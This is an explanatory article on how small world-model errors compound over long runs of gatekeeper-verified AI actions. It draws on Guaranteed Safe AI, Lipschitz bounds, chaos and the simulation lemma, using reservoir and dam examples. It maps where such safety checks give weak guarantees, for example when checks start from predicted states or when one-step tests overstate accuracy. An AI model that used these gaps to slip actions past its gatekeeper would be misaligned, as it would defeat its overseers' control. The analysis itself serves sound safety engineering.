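# World-Model Error over Long Sequences of Verified Actions

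## What does it mean to verify an action against a world model?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a world model predicts how the state of the world changes when an agent takes an action. Engineers may write one by hand as a set of equations, or train a neural network on recorded data. Several proposals for making AI systems safe use a world model to check each action before the system takes it. The system proposes an action, and a separate component called the gatekeeper uses the model to predict the outcome. The gatekeeper allows the action only if the predicted outcome meets a written safety standard.

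No world model is exact. For a single action, the gap between prediction and outcome may be too small to matter. But a system that balances a power grid takes thousands of actions, and each one changes the world from which the next prediction starts. Small errors can add up or multiply over the sequence until passing the check gives little assurance that an action is safe. How long the safety guarantee can last depends on how fast the errors grow and what limits their growth.

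### The three parts of the guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of the architecture, which has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification describes, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof that outsiders can check, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

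A verifier needs a world model to check for harm because harm is an outcome of the AI's actions. It can check a rule such as "never send the command that opens gate 3" from the AI's output alone. To check "never flood the village", it also needs a model of how the command affects the water.

In the formal version, S is a set of world states, A a set of actions and O a set of observations. A policy π gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations and actions. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. It returns a set because the designers may not know the exact probabilities; a model that returns a single distribution is a special case. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and model, for instance the probability that nothing floods.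 The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), which depends on the policy and the model but not on the real world, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

Dalrymple and colleagues set three criteria for a guaranteed safe system, and the third connects the verifier's result to reality. The first two are that the specification must encode society's risk criteria and that the verifier must give a quantitative guarantee with respect to the model. The third is that all potential future effects relevant to the specification "should be modelled (and if feasible conservatively overapproximated) by the world model". To overapproximate is to predict a range of outcomes wide enough to include the true one. The model needs only as much detail as the specification and the setting require, but within those bounds the criterion covers *all* future effects and sets no time limit.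 The verifier cannot confirm that the model meets this criterion, because it takes the model as given. That check is left to auditors, testing and observation while the system runs.

The term "gatekeeper" comes from a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), describes a gatekeeper as an AI whose job is to understand the real-world consequences of another AI's behaviour and keep that behaviour within agreed limits. Dalrymple called for a probabilistic guarantee over a family of plausible starting conditions, which a finite list of test questions cannot give. In the revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow less likely than before, and the programme now funds tools for mathematical modelling and formal verification.

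Looser versions of the gatekeeper also appear in work on agents built from large language models. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a "single-action gate", in which a language model trained as a world model simulates each action and the agent commits only if the simulation indicates success. In another design from the survey, a judge gives each simulated candidate a confidence score, and the agent must propose new candidates if all the scores are too low. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives code for a similar loop. The policy proposes an action, the world model simulates the next ten steps, and a verifier scores the risk. If the verifier finds a hard violation, it substitutes a safe action, and if it is uncertain, the loop requests human input.

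These gates are structured like the architecture but give a weaker guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from Level 0 to Level 5, with a trained black-box simulator at Level 1. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and hold that strong guarantees need Level 8 or higher, where the verifier can at least quantify how much of the space of possibilities it has yet to cover. A "verified action", then, is an action shown to meet the specification *according to the world model*. The evidence may be anything from a language model's guess to a proof, and even a proof does not make the action safe in the real world.

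### How far a proof about a model reaches

Engineers who verify control software had to face this limit early. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) deals with cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software. If the real system fits the model, its behaviour has the properties established by the proof. "Otherwise," the paper warns, "all bets are off." It lists the usual causes of a misfit as faults, uncertain sensor readings, disturbed actuators, and overly strong assumptions about other agents. Some of the misfit is deliberate, because a simpler model is easier to prove things about. *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation* (Platzer, 2018) emphasises that a proof covers infinitely many possible behaviours of the model, which no amount of testing could do, and that it covers the actual machine to the extent that the machine fits the model.

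The worked example in *ModelPlex* is a water tank. Let x be the current level, m the maximum, and τ the longest time that can pass before the controller decides again. The controller measures x and may then choose any net flow between −1 (draining at full rate) and (m − x)/τ. At the upper limit, the water rises by m − x in time τ and reaches the maximum without passing it. The same reasoning applies at every later decision, so the proof covers a run of any length.

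This guarantee is unlimited for the model, but it rests on two assumptions. The first is that the water level changes exactly at the rate of the chosen flow. Mitsch and Platzer point out that this leaves out disturbances in the pipes and the effect of the water level on the flow. The second is that the controller measures the level before every decision. If the measurements stop, nothing corrects the small inaccuracies in the first assumption.

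A model that predicts well can still be wrong about what an action would do. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) distinguishes forecasting what is likely to happen from working out what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions. Suppose the operators of a dam have always opened the gates when heavy rain arrived, so their records show large releases alongside rising water. A model that learned only this correlation could forecast the water level well as long as the same operators stayed in charge, but it would wrongly predict that opening the gates raises the water. A gatekeeper needs to know what an action would cause, because its task is to evaluate actions that the AI might or might not take.

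A more basic objection is that the world may be too complex or chaotic to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, with the guarantee weakened accordingly. They add that every safety method relies on some beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would itself show that the world is predictable enough to model. This last argument seems the weakest of the three. A driver can cross a city reliably without predicting any of the traffic lights, because she looks at each one when she reaches it. Similarly, an AI's reliable execution may show only that it observes and corrects as it goes, not that a model could stay accurate over a long plan.

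### A reservoir with a 50 cm margin

An AI decides once an hour how much water to release from a reservoir. The state is the water level. The action is the amount to release over the next hour, and the policy is the rule the AI uses to choose that amount from its observations so far. The world model predicts the next level by adding the expected inflow to the current level and subtracting the release. The specification is that the water must never rise above a flood limit. Because the engineers know their model is inexact, the gatekeeper approves a release only if the predicted level stays at least 50 cm below the limit.

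The one-step error is the difference between the actual next state and the state the model predicts from the *true* current state. In this reservoir, the model slightly underestimates the inflow, so after each action the water is 1 cm (a fiftieth of the margin) higher than the model predicted from the true level.

To look further ahead, the gatekeeper feeds the model its own output. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, describe this as composing a one-step model with itself. If f is the model, s₀ the true starting state and a₀, a₁, a₂ the actions, the predicted states are

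ŝ₁ = f(s₀, a₀), ŝ₂ = f(ŝ₁, a₁), ŝ₃ = f(ŝ₂, a₂),

and so on. Such a chain is a rollout, and the number of steps over which a prediction or a guarantee is meant to hold is its horizon, T. Only the first link takes a real state as its input. With learned models this creates a further difficulty, as *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* (2024) explains: the model trained on real states, and in a rollout it has to work from predicted ones, which may look like nothing in its training data.

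*Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) defines the accumulated error after t steps as the predicted state minus the true one, ŝₜ − sₜ. In many systems an existing error grows at each step. In the reservoir, the existing error stays the same size and each step adds a new centimetre to it. If the model's estimate of the water level is 10 cm too low, its next prediction will be 11 cm too low. The new errors all have the same sign, so none of them cancel.

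We can compare two hypothetical reservoirs in which the AI keeps the water as high as the gatekeeper allows. The system reads one reservoir's gauge every hour and gets no gauge reading from the other after the start.

| Actions taken | Predicted level | True level, no gauge reading | True level, hourly gauge reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 cm below limit | 49 cm below | 49 cm below |
| 10 | 50 cm below limit | 40 cm below | 49 cm below |
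| 50 | 50 cm below limit | at the limit | 49 cm below |
| 60 | 50 cm below limit | 10 cm above | 49 cm below |

Without readings, the margin is gone after 50 actions, a little over two days, even though every release passed its check, the verifier had no bug, and the specification was correct. An inspector who tested the model the usual way, predicting one hour ahead from measured levels, would have found an error of 1 cm and probably approved the model.

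### Three kinds of error

The growing gap in the third column combines two errors that need different repairs, and the reservoir can have a third error that the table does not show.

A prediction can be wrong because it starts from the wrong current state. At the fifty-first hour, the gatekeeper thinks the water is 50 cm lower than it is, so even a perfect model of the inflow would produce a wrong prediction. A misread sensor has the same effect, as does a valve that jammed halfway during the last release without anyone noticing.

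The model's dynamics can be wrong, in which case it can start from the correct level and still mispredict the level an hour later. The missing centimetre of inflow is an error of this kind. It also caused the wrong current state, because it adds a centimetre to the gap between the predicted and actual levels every hour, and each new prediction starts from the previous wrong level.

A model can also leave out a variable altogether. Suppose that each large release from the dam wears away a little of the river bank below it. A release that was harmless in spring may then break through the bank in autumn, because the AI's own earlier releases have weakened it. A model whose only state is the water level cannot represent the bank's condition, so it can predict the reservoir's level to the millimetre and still fail to predict the flood. Dalrymple and colleagues' third criterion rules out such an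 omission wherever the missing effect bears on the specification, but modellers can only include effects they know about.

### Three ways of checking

How much harm these errors do depends on where each check gets its starting state.

The gatekeeper may verify a whole plan once. The AI submits a schedule of 50 releases, and the gatekeeper uses the model to predict the level after each one, starting from today's measured level. If all 50 predicted levels are acceptable, the schedule runs. The guarantee then has to hold for the full horizon based on one measurement. Dalrymple and colleagues mention shortening the horizon by running the system for a fixed time and then verifying it again. Verifying a policy once is better than verifying a fixed schedule once, because a policy can respond to the gauge while it runs, as the tank controller does. But the proof still has to use the model's predictions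 for future gauge readings.

The gatekeeper may instead verify actions one at a time, starting each check from the state that the previous check predicted. If the model predicts a single next state, this is equivalent to verifying the schedule in advance, and the separate checks add no information about the water. The fiftieth check starts from ŝ₄₉, the same value that the long rollout would have produced, with 49 cm of error already in it.

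A verifier may instead check actions one at a time, each from a newly observed state. The code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* takes the current state as an input to every check, and the caller decides whether that input is a measurement or the last prediction. The code does not record this choice, but much depends on it. With a fresh measurement, the ten-step lookahead would be wrong by at most 10 cm in the reservoir, well inside the margin, and the next check would start again from zero error.

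*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026), on agents that operate a computer through its screen, puts a check of this last kind before every step that changes something. It argues that a separate check after each step would be redundant. If a click failed to have its intended effect, the check before the next action will reveal it, because the conditions for that action assume that the click worked. This is sound for detecting errors, but the error is discovered only after the first action has happened, which is tolerable if the agent opened the wrong menu and less so if it released water. The paper also notes that a message the agent sends directly through a mail service's programming interface leaves nothing on the screen to check and needs a separate safeguard.

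Of the three errors, an hourly gauge reading corrects only the wrong current state, to within the accuracy of the gauge. The dynamics are still wrong, so the next prediction will again be 1 cm too low. The reading stops these errors from accumulating, but removing them requires someone to use the repeated discrepancy to correct the inflow figure. The reading doesn't help with the river bank, because the gauge measures the level behind the dam. Every reading agrees with the model to within a centimetre while the bank continues to wear away with each release the gatekeeper approves.

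## How fast does a small prediction error grow?

In the reservoir with no gauge, the error grew by exactly 1 cm an hour because the existing error didn't affect how fast it grew. In many systems it does. Suppose the reservoir has an overflow channel that carries more water as the level rises. If the true level is above the predicted one, more water escapes in reality than in the model, and the error shrinks. Now suppose water is leaking through a crack in an earth dam and widening the crack. If the true crack is a little wider than the model's estimate, the extra flow widens it faster, and the error grows by more each hour. Two models with the same one-step error can therefore have very different errors after a hundred actions.

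### Old error and new error

Let f be the model, g the true response of the world (with no randomness, for now), and e(t) the distance between the predicted state ŝₜ and the true state sₜ. After the next action aₜ, the model predicts f(ŝₜ, aₜ) and the world moves to g(sₜ, aₜ). We can compare them using a third state, f(sₜ, aₜ), which is the model's prediction from the *true* current state.

The distance between f(ŝₜ, aₜ) and f(sₜ, aₜ) is old error carried forward. The two inputs were e(t) apart, so the outputs are at most L·e(t) apart, where L is the growth factor. The distance between f(sₜ, aₜ) and g(sₜ, aₜ) is the one-step error, which is at most ε. The whole gap cannot exceed the sum of the two parts:

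e(t+1) ≤ L·e(t) + ε.

If the rollout starts from an exact measurement, then e(0) = 0, e(1) ≤ ε, e(2) ≤ Lε + ε, and e(3) ≤ L²ε + Lε + ε. After T steps,

e(T) ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)) = ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1).

When L is exactly 1, the fraction is undefined and the sum is εT. If the starting measurement was wrong by e(0), the bound rises by L^T·e(0). The table gives the bound for ε = 0.01.

| Steps (T) | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.01 | L = 1.1 |
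|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.70 | 1,378 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 10.0 | 20,958 | about 10⁴⁰ |

With L = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the error settles at ε/(1 − L) = 0.1, where each step removes a tenth of the old error (0.01) and adds 0.01 of new error. A million-step plan would be about as accurate as a hundred-step plan. With L = 1 the error grows linearly, and with L = 1.1 it grows exponentially.

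The error in the L = 1.01 column is almost identical to that in the L = 1 column after ten steps, but about 2,000 times larger after a thousand. A short trial may therefore be unable to show whether a system's L is just above or just below 1.

The growth factor also determines which errors contribute most to the total. At L = 1.1, the errors from the first ten steps make up about 61% of the total after 100 steps, because they have had the most time to grow. At L = 0.9, about 65% comes from the last ten steps, because earlier errors have shrunk.

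The reservoir's gatekeeper has a 50 cm margin and picks up a centimetre of new error each hour. If an overflow channel made L = 0.9, the total error would never exceed 10 cm, so the margin would last indefinitely. With L = 1.1, the error would use up the margin in the nineteenth hour, instead of the fiftieth as with L = 1.

### Bias and noise

The bound assumes that every new error pushes in the worst direction, as the reservoir's constant error, or bias, does.

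Suppose instead that the model has the average inflow right and misses only the hourly variation in rainfall, so its predicted level is too low in some hours and too high in others. If these errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, their variances add. At L = 1, the accumulated error after T steps has a variance of Tσ² and a standard deviation of σ√T. After a hundred steps, noise of 0.01 per step typically produces an error of about 0.1, compared with 1 for a bias of the same size.

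If the reservoir's one-centimetre hourly error were random noise instead of bias, the standard deviation of the accumulated error would take 2,500 hours, more than three months, to reach the 50 cm margin. By then the water would have roughly a one-in-six chance of being more than 50 cm above the predicted level, so a careful engineer would stop sooner. To keep three standard deviations inside the margin, she would have to stop after about 280 hours.

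Real models usually have both bias and random noise, and over a long enough run the bias adds more error. A bias of 1 mm an hour and noise of 1 cm in each hourly prediction both add about 10 cm of error after 100 hours, and from then on the bias adds more. Someone inspecting the model could easily miss the bias, because even the average of 100 hourly errors has an uncertainty of 1 mm, as large as the bias.

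There is also reason to expect a model's errors to be biased, because a model is usually a fixed function. If it mispredicts what happens at a certain water level, it makes the same mistake each time the water returns to that level. Errors that behave like independent noise come mostly from events in the world, such as rain or gusts of wind.

Cancellation helps less when L is above 1, because the earliest errors dominate the total and there are too few of them to cancel reliably. At L = 1.1, independent noise of 0.01 per step typically grows to about 300 after 100 steps. This is smaller than the 1,378 reached when all the errors have the same sign, but still too large for the prediction to be useful.

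### Chaos and the logarithmic horizon

A model can have perfect dynamics and still start from a slightly wrong state. In that case ε is zero, and the whole error comes from the growth of e(0). Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, studied this case with three equations for convection in a layer of fluid that is warm below and cool above. The equations contain no randomness. In his numerical solution, the convection oscillated regularly for some 1,650 time steps, with slowly growing swings. It then began to reverse direction at irregular intervals, and it did not settle into a repeating pattern in the 6,000 steps he tabulated.

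Lorenz recorded the successive peaks of one variable and found that each peak almost exactly determined the next. He then replaced the curve linking them with a simple rule for numbers between 0 and 1. The rule doubles a number below ½, and subtracts a number above ½ from 1 before doubling the result. In both cases, it doubles a small gap between two numbers.

Suppose two sequences start at 0.200 and 0.201. The first then alternates between 0.4 and 0.8 forever. The second continues 0.402, 0.804, 0.392, 0.784, and at first looks much the same. After nine steps the first is at 0.4 and the second is at 0.912, so the gap has grown from 0.001 to 0.512.

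Lorenz concluded that if the atmosphere behaves in this way, no method can predict its sufficiently distant future unless the present conditions are known exactly. He did not claim to know how distant that was, and wrote that it could be "a few days or a few centuries". This behaviour is now called chaos, but Lorenz did not use the word in 1963, according to Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*.

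In the doubling rule the growth factor is 2 everywhere. In most systems it varies from state to state, and over a long run the product of all the factors determines the error. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average exponential rate of growth:

λ = (1/T) ln(e(T)/e(0)), for a very small starting error and a very large T.

If the growth factor is constant, λ is ln L. A positive λ means small errors grow exponentially. *Predictability*, by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, calls such a system chaotic.

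A bound based on the worst step can be correct but too loose to be useful, because the average growth per step can be far lower. Suppose a system alternately doubles an error and shrinks it to 0.4 of its size. L must be 2 to cover the worst step, so the recursion allows a starting error to grow by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ over 100 steps. The error actually shrinks to 0.8 of its size every two steps, and after 100 steps it is about one seventy-thousandth of its starting size.

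How far ahead can one predict when λ is positive? Boffetta and colleagues give the standard estimate. If the prediction is usable until the error reaches some tolerance, then

usable horizon ≈ (1/λ) ln(tolerance / starting error).

The number of steps before the error reaches the tolerance grows only logarithmically with the accuracy of the starting measurement. At L = 1.1, λ is about 0.095, so a tenfold smaller starting error adds ln 10/0.095, or about 24 steps. With a tolerance of 1, a starting error of 0.1 gives about 24 steps, 0.01 gives 48, and 0.001 gives 72. If a step is an hour, each tenfold improvement in the instruments adds about one day.

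A better model is subject to the same limit. With an exact start, a tolerance of 1 and L = 1.1, a one-step error of 0.01 gives a horizon of about 25 steps, and an error of 0.001 gives about 48. At L = 1, the same improvement in a biased model would multiply the horizon by ten. So whether a more accurate world model is worthwhile depends a good deal on the system it predicts.

Weather forecasts may gain less from more accurate starting conditions than the logarithm suggests. *The Ultimate Limit of Mid-latitude Day-to-Day Weather Predictability* puts the current practical limit for day-to-day forecasts at about 10 days and estimates that, even with a perfect model, a tenfold reduction in the uncertainty of the starting conditions would add at most three or four days. *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) defends an estimate of at most five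 days by Zhang and colleagues, whose methods Žagar and Szunyogh had questioned.

In the simple formula, a second tenfold reduction in error adds as much time as the first, so in principle any horizon can be reached. In the atmosphere, tiny errors from small-scale instabilities spread to larger scales. If the smallest errors also grow fastest, each further reduction adds less time than the last and the horizon has a limit, which *The Ultimate Limit* puts at around two weeks. Forecasters deal with this by starting each forecast from new observations.

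For a system with no such record of forecasts, Lorenz suggested finding the horizon by running the model twice from nearly identical starting states and comparing the runs. This takes little computation, and anyone building a gatekeeper could do it. However, it measures the model's growth factor, so if the model lacks one of the world's instabilities, the estimated horizon will be too long.

Even in a chaotic system, the error does not grow forever. In the doubling rule, doubling the gap of 0.512 would make it more than 1, which is impossible between two numbers that both lie between 0 and 1. The gap at the tenth step is instead 0.624. Lorenz showed that every solution of his convection equations ends up inside a bounded region and stays there, so the error is limited there too. Once the error is as large as that region, the prediction is no better than a random guess at a plausible state.

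This makes a weather forecast useless, but a safety check may still work. If every state in the region meets the specification, the gatekeeper doesn't need to predict which one the system will be in.

### What the Lipschitz bound assumes

The recursion above applies to a deterministic world. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version for worlds with randomness, where the model and the world each give a probability distribution over next states. They measure the gap between two distributions with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that earth must be moved to turn a pile shaped like one distribution into a pile shaped like the other.

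A function is Lipschitz if there is a limit to how much it can stretch the distance between two inputs, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest such stretch. Let K₁ be the constant for the model and K₂ the constant for the world. In the report's notation, the theorem gives

error after T steps ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)), where L is the *smaller* of K₁ and K₂.

This is the same sum as before, but the smaller constant is enough because we can choose the intermediate state in two ways. The derivation above used the model's prediction from the true state, so the old error grew at the model's rate. If we instead use the world's response to the predicted state, the old error grows at the world's rate. Both bounds hold, so we can use the tighter one.

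The theorem also requires the one-step error to be at most ε at every state and for every action, so building a model with a small K₁ does not by itself prevent large errors in an unstable world. A stable model of an unstable world violates this requirement badly. Suppose the world multiplies the state by 1.1 at each step and the model multiplies it by 0.9. At a state of size s, the one-step error is 0.2s, which grows with the state. Asadi and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in experiments on two standard balancing tasks, a pole on a cart and a pendulum. They limited the learned model's weights to different degrees, and an intermediate limit produced the best control policies.

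The requirement about every state and action is hard to meet in practice. Testing a model on recorded data gives its average error on the recorded states, but the theorem requires its largest error anywhere, including on states that nobody has recorded. For a neural network, testing alone cannot establish that largest error.

The growth factor is also a worst case, and a single location can determine it. Asadi and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid, where the Lipschitz constant is 2. If two robots stand one above the other and both try to move right, but a wall stops one of them, the distance between them grows from one cell to two. Most moves on the grid leave the distance unchanged, but with L = 2 the bound reaches 1,023ε after ten steps and may soon exceed the width of the grid.

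In some systems, however, the error equals the bound at every horizon. One example is a linear world that multiplies the state by K at each step, with a model that does the same and adds a constant bias. The reservoir with no gauge is this case with K = 1. No proof from the same assumptions can therefore give a smaller bound, and an engineer who wants one has to know more about the system.

The theorem also assumes that the model and the world receive the same sequence of actions, fixed in advance. An AI that chooses its actions based on the predicted state will choose differently when the prediction is wrong, and the difference in actions adds to the difference in states.

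### Does error always compound exponentially?

People who work on learned models often say that errors "compound", which suggests exponential growth, as with compound interest. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) still lists compounding prediction errors among the field's open challenges. But *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a "horizon-squared" error, which is how the total error over all steps grows when the error at each step increases in proportion to time.

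Nathan Lambert, Kristofer Pister and Roberto Calandra tested how prediction errors grow in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*. Their main experiment used artificial linear systems with three state variables and eigenvalues they could choose. In the long run, a linear system multiplies an error at each step by the size of its largest eigenvalue. They chose values from 0.01, where the effect of past states disappears almost at once, to 1.1, where the system is unstable.

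For each eigenvalue, the researchers trained small neural networks (two hidden layers of 256 units) on 100 simulated runs with random actions and a little random noise. They then measured the accumulated error on 100 new runs. They did the same for three simulated robots: a cart balancing a pole, a reaching arm, and a quadrotor drone.

In the stable linear systems, the error did not compound and soon reached a steady value. As the eigenvalue approached 1, accuracy fell quickly. Above 1, the predictions diverged too fast to plot sensibly. Network size had little effect on the error in the linear systems compared with the eigenvalue, and extra training data made little difference beyond the first few runs. On the robots, the choice of model could matter, but the ranking of the models changed from one robot to the next. More random noise in the system raised the general level of error without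 making it diverge faster.

Lambert and colleagues conclude that the system's own dynamics influence long-run error most. The recursion predicts this, but two features of the experiment make the result weaker evidence than it seems.

The unstable systems were also harder to learn because their states ranged over far larger values. The average was about 700,000 for an eigenvalue of 1.1, compared with about 0.01 for the most stable systems. A network that has to cover such a wide range loses precision on small values, so ε probably rose along with L in the experiment.

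The error can level off even when the predictions are poor. A stable system with small inputs settles near zero whatever its starting state. On these systems, always predicting zero did about as well as the neural networks, so the error stayed small partly because there was little left to predict. On the robots, too, the error often levelled off or grew only slowly after a while, but in most cases the predictions were already useless for control by then. The team also trained networks on Lorenz's convection equations, where the error stayed bounded and oscillated, as expected when both the prediction and the truth must stay within a bounded region.

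A further experiment shows that an error can grow rapidly even when the eigenvalues are stable. The researchers fixed every eigenvalue at 0.5 and raised the number of state variables from 3 to 81. The error grew rapidly because each variable fed into many others. The same effect appears in a system with two variables, where the next x is 0.5x + y and the next y is 0.5y. Both eigenvalues are 0.5, but an error of 1 in y becomes an error of 1 in x and 0.5 in y one step later, which is larger in total, before it eventually dies away. With many variables, this temporary growth can be large and last for many steps. When the researchers limited the strength of the connections between variables, adding more variables no longer made the error compound faster.

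They also let the controller choose each action from the predicted state, instead of feeding the model the actions from the recorded run. The error rose about tenfold on all three robots. When a gatekeeper simulates a policy several steps ahead, the policy also chooses its actions from predicted states, so a test on recorded actions is likely to overstate the model's accuracy.

Prediction error grows exponentially only if the growth factor, L, stays above 1 on average, and only while the error is small compared with the range of the system. L depends largely on the system being modeled. A larger network does not remove this growth, because an accurate model of an unstable system is also unstable. Lowering L usually requires changing the system, for instance by adding an overflow channel or a controller that pushes the state back towards a target.

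All of this assumes that we can measure how far apart two states are. This is easy for water levels and robot joints. It is much less clear how to do it for an AI agent that edits files and sends messages. A deleted file is not a small distance from an intact one, and one wrong character in a file name can make the next command act on the wrong file. In such settings, it may be more natural to measure how *often* the model's prediction is wrong than how far it is from the truth. The probability of a wrong prediction then adds up over the sequence.

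## How much can model error add to the risk of harm?

Measuring how often a model is wrong, instead of by how much, also suits safety specifications, because they tend to limit the probability of harm. For example, a specification might require the chance of flooding over the next six weeks to be below one in a million. An engineer therefore needs to know how much a small error in the model's probabilities at each step can add to the probability of harm over the whole run.

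### Disagreement as a probability

Suppose the model predicts that a sluice gate will open fully 99% of the time and jam halfway 1% of the time. In reality, it opens fully 98.9% of the time, jams halfway 1%, and breaks off 0.1%. The total variation distance is the largest difference between any one event's probabilities under the two distributions. Here it is 0.001, which is the difference in the probability that the gate breaks off.

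Let δ be the largest such distance for a single step, over all states and actions. The distributions for the gate share 98.9% + 1% = 99.9% of their probability, and in general two distributions at distance δ share 1 − δ. Many papers instead use the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes and equals 2δ.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma is the standard result on how one-step errors affect long-run results. It shows that if every transition probability and reward in a model is close enough to the true one, a policy earns nearly the same total reward over T steps in the model as in the world. The allowed error shrinks as a fixed power of T rather than exponentially. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* to determine when an exploring agent has visited a state often enough to plan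 with its own estimates of what happens there.

Kearns and Singh's proof separates common transitions from rare ones. On a path of T common transitions, a relative error of at most Δ in each probability changes the path's probability by a factor between (1 − Δ)^T and (1 + Δ)^T, which stays near 1 if Δ is much smaller than 1/T. For paths that include a rare transition, they assume the largest possible effect on the total and show that such paths are improbable enough to ignore. Ignoring these paths is harder to justify in safety work, because disasters are usually rare transitions.

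To apply the lemma to safety, let the "reward" be 1 for each hour the village is under water and 0 for every other hour. The total reward is then the number of flooded hours.

Researchers often use a version in which later hours count for less. Each step multiplies the weight of future reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1. With γ = 0.999, a flooded hour 1,000 hours from now counts 37% as much as one now. The weights of all future hours add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 1,000, which is called the effective horizon. If V is the expected discounted total in the world and V̂ the total in the model, the lemma gives

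|V − V̂| ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)².

An error of up to r in the reward at each step would add r/(1 − γ). In a safety check, r can be zero, because the specification defines which hours count as flooded.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces a flaw in this bound to its usual proof. The proof adds another δ of misplaced probability at every step without accounting for the probability already misplaced, so after enough steps the total exceeds 100%.

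### How much agreement survives each step

Lobel and Parr avoid this by tracking the overlap between model and world. Suppose δ is 0.1 and both start from the same state. After one step they agree on at least 90% of the probability. Wherever that 90% has landed, the model and the world again agree on at least nine-tenths of what happens next, so they still share at least 81% after two steps and 73% after three. In general,

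overlap after t steps ≥ (1 − δ)^t.

Adding the errors instead would give a disagreement of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, which passes 1 at the eleventh step, even though the overlap never falls below zero.

With exact rewards, Lobel and Parr's bound on the discounted total is

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

The table compares the two bounds for γ = 0.999, as a percentage of the largest possible total.

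| One-step error (δ) | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.0001 | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| 0.01 | 999% | 90.9% |

For a very accurate model the bounds almost coincide, so the improvement helps least where a safety engineer would want to work.

Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches the new bound exactly, so nobody can improve the bound without extra assumptions. We can adapt their two-state example to a dam that is either intact or broken. In the model, an intact dam stays intact forever, but in the world it breaks with probability δ each hour and then stays broken. The model's one-step error is never more than δ, yet its expected number of flooded hours differs from the true expected number by the full amount of the bound.

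Kearns and Singh drew almost the same two-state system to show that a policy's long-run results can take about 1/δ steps to appear. A trial of the dam much shorter than 1/δ hours will therefore probably end with the dam intact and no sign of error in the model.

### From one moment to a whole run

A specification such as "the water never rises above the limit" depends on the whole run, so the overlap at one moment doesn't directly apply to it. We can extend the argument by imagining the model and the world running side by side, from the same state and under the same policy.

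At each step we draw the two runs' next states together, using a construction called a coupling. With probability at least 1 − δ, both runs get the same state, drawn from the part that their distributions share. Otherwise each run gets a state from the part of its distribution that the other distribution lacks. Each run on its own still follows its own probabilities exactly.

Until the runs part, they have the same history, so the policy chooses the same action in both, even if it reacts to every observation. The Lipschitz bound on state error needed a fixed sequence of actions, but this argument does not. After T steps the runs are still together with probability at least (1 − δ)^T, and in that case harm has happened in both or in neither. Therefore

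|true chance of harm within T steps − modelled chance| ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^T ≤ Tδ.

In *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, Bian and Abate (2017) prove this bound for any event that depends on a limited number of steps. They also use a leaking state like the dam to show that no smaller bound holds in general.

The same bound explains the "horizon-squared" error in the literature on learned models. With δ = 0.0001 and a horizon of 1,000 hours, the dam has about a 9.5% chance of breaking. If it breaks, it stays broken for the rest of the run, about 500 hours on average, so the expected number of flooded hours is about 48. Doubling a short horizon roughly doubles both the chance of a break and the length of the flood that follows, so the total amount of harm grows in proportion to T², while the chance of harm grows in proportion to T.

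The result depends on comparing complete next states. Suppose a valve has 101 positions from closed to open, and an auditor checks only the probability that it ends up in *some* position. A command that closes the valve and a command that opens it would then look identical. The chance of a flood may differ by only 1 percentage point between neighbouring positions, but it differs by 100 percentage points between the two ends. Bian and Abate show that a looser definition of one-step similarity from earlier work allows this. However small the tolerance, the chance of reaching a given state within two steps can differ by 100 percentage points.

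Error from deliberate simplification counts toward the same error budget. Engineers often merge similar states because the full model has too many to check, a difficulty known as state space explosion. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) suggests approximate models as a remedy. If merging states introduces an error of δ₁ per step and the full model was already wrong by δ₂, the total error per step may be as large as δ₁ + δ₂.

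### A one-in-a-million certificate

Suppose a verifier proves that, according to the model, the chance of a flood over the next 1,000 hourly releases is at most one in a million. The model's probabilities are within δ = 0.0001 of the truth at every step, which would be very good for a learned model. The true chance of a flood may still be as high as

0.000001 + 1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 9.5%.

This is about 95,000 times the certified figure. Almost all of the possible risk comes from the model's error, so a more careful proof about the same model would barely change the total.

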